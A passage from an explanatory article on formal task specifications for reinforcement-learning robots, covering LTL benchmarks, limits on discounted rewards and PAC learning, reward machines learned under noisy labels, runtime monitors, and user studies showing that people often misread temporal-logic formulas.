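| LTL2Action | the remaining formula | 58% | 4% | 34% |
| RAD-embeddings | an encoding of the automaton | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals found by a search | 85% | 63% | 72% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal | 98% | 96% | 96% |

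Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to formulas unlike those in training. That must be mostly right for LTL2Action, but for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL the extra length is enough to explain the drop. The same holds to within two percentage points in the benchmark's letter grid and robot-arm environments. Breaking an unfamiliar formula into familiar subgoals seems to work better than using a network to interpret the whole formula.

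Endless tasks were harder. When the robot had to keep visiting two zones and never touch two others, it touched a forbidden zone in 46% of trials with GCRL-LTL, 34% with DeepLTL and 4% with GenZ-LTL, the only method that treats a ban as a hard constraint. Tasks for teams of robots were harder still. Guo and colleagues took policies trained on one robot and ran them on several, and the best method completed 69% of the tasks that required cooperation. Some of these tasks need one robot to wait for another, and the policies cannot communicate.

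GenZ-LTL comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The environments also identify the robot's zone without error, which a camera would not do.

### What no number of samples can guarantee

Discounting causes trouble for tasks with no deadline. Suppose the robot has the parcel and only has to reach the door eventually. It can take a shortcut through a storeroom, which leads straight to the door half the time and locks the robot in for good the other half. Or it can take one step to the lift and wait. The lift arrives with probability ε at each step and leads to the door. Waiting succeeds with probability 1, so it is better by the specification.

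Now let the compiled reward be 1 for arriving, with discount factor γ. The returns are

$$\text{shortcut: } \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{lift: } \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma+\varepsilon\gamma}$$

and the shortcut has the higher return whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, that means any lift that comes less than about 1% of the time. If ε is 0.5%, the lift's return is 0.33, and a perfectly trained robot takes the shortcut and gets locked in on half of its trips. Raising γ fixes this lift, but a slower one brings the problem back, and the designer doesn't know ε in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an example of this form to explain a theorem from 2021. For some tasks without a deadline, no discounted reward function gives the right optimal policy in every environment.

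A second theorem rules out the guarantee that people would want from an algorithm that learns directly from the formula, without rewards. The guarantee is that the algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that after some number of samples, its policy is very likely to be close to the best one. That number may depend on how many states and actions there are and on the required accuracy, but not on the environment's probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

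Suppose there are two lifts and only one works. The robot starts at the east lift and can wait there or cross to the west lift, with no way back. The working lift comes with probability *x* at each step. The robot succeeds with probability 1 if it chooses the working lift, because it can wait as long as it takes, and never succeeds if it chooses the other.

If the algorithm takes a million samples and *x* is one in a billion, the chance that either lift arrives in any of them is at most 0.1%. The data will almost certainly be the same whichever lift works, so the algorithm will produce the same policy in both cases, and that policy is useless in one of them. Tossing a coin to choose a lift still fails half the time. Taking a trillion samples doesn't help, because *x* could be even smaller.

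A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has 1,000 steps and *x* is one in a billion, even the right lift gets it to the door only about once in a million attempts. Choosing the wrong lift therefore barely lowers the success rate, and both policies are close to optimal. If *x* is large enough to matter, the robot can learn which lift works. For the choice to change the success rate by one percentage point, *x* must be about 1 in 100,000, and some 300,000 steps of waiting at the working lift give a 95% chance of seeing it arrive. The compiled reward is also simply 1 at the deadline if the trajectory satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. Discounting can't change the ranking of policies because the reward always comes at the same step.

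The tutorial cites a proof that PAC guarantees are possible for exactly those specifications that a fixed number of initial steps can settle. Guarantees are also possible for other tasks if the designer has extra knowledge, such as a lower limit on every nonzero probability. For example, a designer who knows that a working lift comes at least once in 10,000 steps can rule out the possibility that it comes only once in a billion.

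These are worst-case results, and agents often have no trouble learning tasks without deadlines. For most real deliveries, a specification with a deadline is probably closer to what the designer wanted anyway.

### When the labels are wrong

A false report can put the machine in the wrong stage, so Parac and colleagues keep a probability for each stage and give them all to the policy. In one of their examples, a coffee robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, but a report of coffee is only about 65% likely to be correct because 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine.

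Errors still accumulate. After a 100-step walk that never goes near a coffee machine, the update rule would give an average probability of 49% that the robot had collected coffee, while a plain machine would wrongly register coffee on 63% of such walks. The rule uses only the sensor's reports and the overall frequency of coffee machines, not the robot's position. The policy also receives the position, which can help it discount some of these errors.

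Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM, which also had to learn the reward machine, on three office tasks and three tasks with moving balls. The noisy sensor's reports were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the noise level. Prob-IRM took longer to learn than an agent with a handwritten machine but matched it on nearly all the tasks. The exception was visiting four places in order at the 80% level, where one unusually difficult set of maps pulled the results down. An earlier method that trusted every label did well on the office tasks without noise and much worse with it. A network with general-purpose memory and no reward machine never reliably solved the office tasks.

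In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy (or the first two, in a task with no fixed order). The noise was also milder than the percentages make it seem. In an office with two coffee machines, a sensor must be about 99.5% accurate for its reports to be correct 80% of the time, so the 99% sensor from the example would have been noisier than any sensor in these tests. Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when a task has ended and whether it succeeded, so for a delivery robot, somebody would have to confirm each delivery.

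### Machines learned from experience

Prob-IRM learns its machine by randomly sampling ten definite versions of each uncertain record, based on the record's probabilities, and searching for a small machine that fits most of them. It may ignore rare versions, since these are probably sensor errors. Prob-IRM searches again when the machine's predictions about success and failure become too inaccurate.

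Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines don't use labels. They replace events with conditions on the agent's raw state, such as "*x* is at least 5 and below 6, and *y* is at least 5 and below 6" for a room. The learning algorithm starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent until the machine predicts a reward that differs from the real one. It stores that trajectory as a counterexample, uses a constraint solver to find the machine with the fewest states that fits every counterexample so far, and starts training again.

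In the office with discrete positions, this recovered a machine that gave the right rewards on every possible trajectory, with one state fewer than the original. With continuous positions, the boundaries were slightly off, such as 4.99995 instead of 5. The learned machine lists the steps of the task in order, which is useful to someone who has inherited an undocumented environment, but the reader has to work out that the box between 5 and 6 is an office. The task also gave a different reward for each step, whereas the delivery machine gives a reward only at the end, which leaves a learner with much less information.

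Noise in the rewards causes a different problem. Corazza and colleagues, in work first published in 2022, describe an agent that collects equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events can earn 0.95 on one day and 1 on another, and no ordinary reward machine fits both. A learner that requires an exact fit either finds no machine or keeps adding states to explain the price changes. Their stochastic reward machines attach a range of rewards to each transition instead of a single number. The best policy depends only on the average rewards, so the learner does not need to recover the full distributions. It must be given a limit on the size of the noise in advance.

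Neural networks can also supply the labels, as in the system described earlier that uses a vision-language model. A person can still read the machine, but not how the network identifies the events that the machine depends on.

### What becomes explainable

After a trip, the designer can run the recorded events through the machine and get a short account of it:

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
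| What was the robot doing at step 30? | taking the parcel to the door | the machine was in *carrying* |
| Did the trip succeed? | no | the machine ended in *failed* |
| What went wrong? | it touched the wet patch at step 37 | the transition into *failed* |
| Why did it turn left at step 35? | unknown | the policy network |
| Will it stay dry tomorrow? | unknown | tests, or analysis of the network |

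The top three answers are exact if the labels are correct. The return of 6.39 alone doesn't give any of them. DiRL's estimates for each leg also explain why the robot plans to go to the far shelf.

Individual actions are still as hard to explain as before. SPECTRL trains a separate small network for each stage, which narrows down where a decision came from, but nobody can read those networks either. The stage's name also doesn't show what the network has learned to do. If the shelf always stood at the end of a blue corridor in training, the network may have learned to follow blue walls whenever the stage is *empty*. If the shelf is then moved, the display will still read "fetching the parcel" as the robot sets off down the wrong corridor. The robot would have learned a wrong goal, as the agent in CoinRun did, but within a single stage. The designer can at least test whether the stage matters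 by putting the robot in the same place with the machine in *empty* and then in *carrying*, and comparing its moves.

The same machine can also run alongside the robot in use and raise an alarm when it enters *failed*. That alarm comes too late to keep the robot out of the wet patch. A monitor that tracks the distance to the patch is more useful, because it can give a warning while there is still time to stop. The 2025 tutorial also mentions safeguards that block actions that would violate the specification, and methods that calculate which states a network could lead to. A monitor can't catch every failure, however. For example, it can't detect a violation of a requirement to reach the door *eventually* unless the designer sets a deadline, because a robot that is still circling the corridors could reach the door later.

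## Testing whether people can read specifications

Training and monitoring both assume that the designer's formula is correct. If it is wrong, a robot can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing, and a monitor built from the same formula will not raise an alarm. Software can *verify* that a system meets a specification, but a person has to *validate* the specification by judging whether it captures what its author wants.

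Researchers often recommend formal specifications for this job, claiming that people can read them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence by searching a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could understand formal specifications. Three cited social science to support their approach, and none of the 25 had anyone other than the authors interpret a specification.

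Even when a formula is short and each of its symbols has a defined meaning, a reader may not be able to work out which behaviour it permits. People usually cite these two properties to argue that formulas are easier to understand than neural networks, which have a huge number of parameters that mean nothing individually.

Claims like this still appear. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns STL formulas from wireless network data and describes them as human-readable specifications that network operators can validate and act on. It highlights results showing that the formulas are accurate, varied and not very complex.

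### Judging plans for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, using capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification that blue's plans would satisfy, and chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins
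- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Everyone first learned the rules and notation and did practice questions with feedback. They then answered 30 questions from a pool of 60. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

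Participants tended to answer "valid". When a specification was valid, they were right significantly more often than wrong. When it allowed blue to lose, they were wrong significantly more often than right, and this effect was even larger. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety check, wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error, because the reader approves a specification that permits a failure.

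Accuracy did not differ detectably among the three formats, although participants tended to prefer the English text. That version replaced all the symbols with words, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

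### Drawing examples before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy from education research, making learners do something with the material. In their game, the blue agent wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red agent. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications, this time choosing between only two answers, "blue will always win" and "blue could lose".

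A control group just answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification, either three winning ones to answer "valid" or one losing one to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each drawing and rejected any that broke the specification. The analysis left out four people who had thought aloud during the task and eight who had effectively given up.

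| Group | People analysed | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawings, unchecked | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawings, checked by software | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing roughly doubled the time without significantly improving the answers. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of checked drawings, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points, so a useful gain is still possible.

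The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help more. In the unchecked group, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification. Drawing correct trajectories wasn't enough either, because when the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that satisfied it.

For example, suppose a specification requires blue to reach the goal within 30 steps and to stay more than one space away from red for the first 20. A reader can easily draw three quick runs that satisfy this and win. But blue also satisfies it, and loses, if it keeps its distance for 20 steps, passes within one space of red at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 30. The three winning runs show only that blue can win, not that it must. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged.

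The accuracy figures of 45% in the earlier study and 65% in the later one are not directly comparable. The earlier study had two "invalid" answers, one for specifications that no plan can satisfy and one for specifications that a losing plan can satisfy. Confusing the two counted as an error, so merging them would raise the 45% by an unknown amount. The later study also used a different game and longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49, and Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up.

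### How people misread LTL

These scores don't show which parts of a formula people get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied this for linear temporal logic with students in an applied logic course and with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. They also decided whether a formula was true of one particular trajectory. The wrong answers in translation were as follows:

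| | Students, written survey | Researchers | Students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Students were much better at reading formulas than at writing them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a correct English translation can hide a misunderstanding. A student can translate *red* **U** *green* as "red is on until green is on" without knowing that the formula is false if green never comes on. About half of the students in the written survey, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, showed signs of believing that it could still be true. Someone with this misconception would think that ¬*wet* **U** *door* allows the delivery robot to stay dry and never reach the door.

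Writing errors can be just as subtle. One question asked for a formula stating that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A common answer was

$$\mathbf{F}(red \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg red)$$

In words, at some step the light is on, and from the next step onwards it is off for good. People who wrote this seem to have assumed that "some step" is the first time the light comes on. But **F** is satisfied if any step will do, including the last of several flashes. The correct formula also requires the light to be off at every earlier step:

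$$\neg red \;\mathbf{U}\; (red \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg red)$$

| Light at each step | With **F** | With **U** |
|---|---|---|
| off, on, off, off, … | true | true |
| on, off, on, off, off, … | true | false |
| off, off, off, … | false | false |

The middle row shows the mistake, because the **F** formula still holds when the light is on twice. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues had seen it in a robotics paper and in research talks.

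The most common writing error was to leave out **G**, the operator for "always". Readers often made the opposite mistake and added a **G** that wasn't there. They read *red* → **X X X** *red* as a rule for every step, but it applies only if the light is on at the first step. This mistake could matter a lot in a safety rule. If there is no alarm at the first step, the formula *alarm* → **X** *stopped* is true of the whole trip even if the robot ignores every later alarm. A reviewer who mentally adds the missing **G** will approve the formula, thinking it covers every alarm.

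Most of the participants were students at one university, and they had no software to help them. But the follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found similar problems elsewhere. It includes a version of LTL for trajectories that end, as a delivery does. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Match a trajectory | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
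|---|---|---|---|
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a temporal logic symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups didn't all get the same questions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But matching was easiest and writing was hardest in every row.

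### One trajectory or all of them

A defender of specifications could reply that Siu and Hurley set an unusually hard task. A reader can match a formula to one trajectory by working through the steps and checking each condition, but validating a specification requires considering every trajectory that satisfies it and making sure none is unacceptable. The symposium researchers got 92% of the matching questions right, so perhaps people can read formulas well enough, and validation is a separate problem of searching through possible trajectories.

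This point has some merit, but it isn't enough to support the original claim. Siu and colleagues argue that someone responsible for a robot is more likely to judge whether a set of rules is adequate than to check trajectories one at a time. Their reanalysis of the 2022 LTL data also suggests that people find it harder to recognise that a trajectory breaks a formula than that it satisfies one, so the bias isn't limited to the harder task.

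A computer could take over the search if someone told it precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. This would be easy in the two grid games, because winning has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues chose such a simple goal so that every question had an objectively correct answer, and they use it as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to encode, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For a wish like that, the designer would have to write another specification of what is unacceptable, and a person would have to validate it too.

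### Training and experience

Experience with formal methods seems to help a little. In Siu and colleagues' study, the correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

Siu and colleagues also summarise older studies of Z, another specification language. Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists sometimes reasoned about specifications as if reading everyday language, especially when the symbols referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but did not help them interpret it correctly. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course scored 89% on recognising symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

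The embedded systems students' error rates fell after the lecture even though the second set of questions was harder, so some teaching may help. But the study had no comparison group, and the students may have learned as much from the first survey as from the lecture.

More practice aimed at specific errors might do better. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor built from the catalogue of misconceptions. The tutor creates each wrong option by changing a correct formula to reflect a known misconception, for example by deleting a **G**. If a learner picks that option, the tutor shows a trajectory that exposes the mistake. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception, and it adjusts later questions to target that misconception.

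By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Missing or imagined **G**s accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. These totals pool everyone's answers, so they show which mistakes persist but not whether the tutor corrects them.

*Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game meant to teach the basics of temporal logic to everyday people, including students starting a logic course. Formulas of temporal logic determine when a player can cast a spell and what enemies can do, so players have to read them to play well. The paper describes the game's design but not how much players learn from it.

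### Better notation

Another reply is that people struggle with long formulas rather than with specifications as such. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split a long LTL formula into short ones with names. Suppose a robot has to move item *a* first, then items *b* and *c* in either order. A single formula for this is

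$$\mathbf{F}\big(pick_a \wedge \mathbf{F}(place_a \wedge \mathbf{F}(pick_b \wedge \mathbf{F}\,place_b) \wedge \mathbf{F}(pick_c \wedge \mathbf{F}\,place_c))\big)$$

In the hierarchical version, the top formula refers to three jobs, and each job has its own formula:

$$\mathbf{F}(job_a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,job_b \wedge \mathbf{F}\,job_c), \qquad job_a = \mathbf{F}(pick_a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,place_a), \text{ and so on}$$

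Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online, all with a background in science or engineering. Participants saw four tasks in both notations and chose which of four English descriptions matched each formula.

| | Single formula | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 86% |
| Average time per question | 78 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Preferred, over seven other comparisons | 27% | 73% |

This is the most encouraging result for notation, but it probably overstates the benefit. Luo and Liu removed responses with low accuracy on the same kind of questions, leaving only 20. The reported accuracy is therefore higher than a typical reader would achieve, and we don't know how the filtering affected the gap between the notations. Picking the right description from a list of four is also much easier than validating a specification.

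The paired formulas weren't equivalent either, as Luo and Liu acknowledge. In the example, the single formula requires the robot to pick up *b* after placing *a*. The hierarchical version lets a robot that can carry several items pick up *b* first, as long as it finishes the job for *a* before the job for *b*. A reader could match the hierarchical formula to "first *a*, then *b* and *c*" and still be surprised when the robot picks up *b* first.

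Length also may not be the main difficulty. Neither STL study found that longer or more deeply nested specifications led to significantly more errors, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction.

### Tools that generate examples

If people tend to imagine only the trajectories they expect, software could show them the others. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used a tool called STL Debugger while translating dangerous motorway situations from a safety standard into STL. The user writes a formula, and the tool generates a signal that satisfies it. If the signal looks wrong, the formula needs to change. An early definition of danger was so loose that the tool generated a signal with two vehicles too far apart to affect each other, so the team adopted a stricter definition.

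The tool can also compare two versions of a formula by looking for a signal that satisfies one and not the other. Comparing the two red-light formulas would produce something like "on, off, on, off", and most people would see that the light is on twice. The reader then only has to recognise the problem case instead of thinking of it themselves. The evidence so far is Reimann and colleagues' own experience, and several of them helped develop the tool.

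Drawing examples didn't clearly help Hurley and colleagues' participants, but the participants had to come up with the examples themselves. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate varied trajectories that only just satisfy the specification, as measured by STL's grades, because these may be edge cases. This could still miss important failures, because a losing run can satisfy the specification by a wide margin. In the example where blue brushes past red at step 25, the time limit is too short, so the losing run can get a high grade by staying far from red for the first 20 steps.

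*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* also requires the language models to write short explanations linking each part of a requirement to part of the formula, and discusses a program that draws a formula as a timeline. Both are meant to let people without training in logic check a translation. If the same model writes the formula and the explanation, misinterpreting the requirement may lead it to write an explanation that doesn't match what the formula means. A picture or example computed from the formula doesn't have this problem.

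Siu and colleagues also propose having tools show several specifications and ask which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single one is, so that the reader can't simply approve whatever is on the screen.

### Are specifications easier to check than reward functions?

None of these studies showed the same readers a task both as a specification and as a reward function, so they don't show whether replacing a reward function with a specification makes a designer's mistakes easier to find. Their percentages can't be compared with those from the Hungry Thirsty study or the studies of reward bars, because the people, tasks and questions were different.

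A fair test could give half of the participants a formula and the other half a reward function with its discount factor, both for the same gridworld. Each participant would say whether an agent that satisfied the formula, or maximised the return, could still do something unacceptable. Participants with the formula would have to search all the trajectories that satisfy it for an unacceptable one. Participants with the reward function would have fewer trajectories to check, since only the ones with the highest return matter, but they would first have to identify them.
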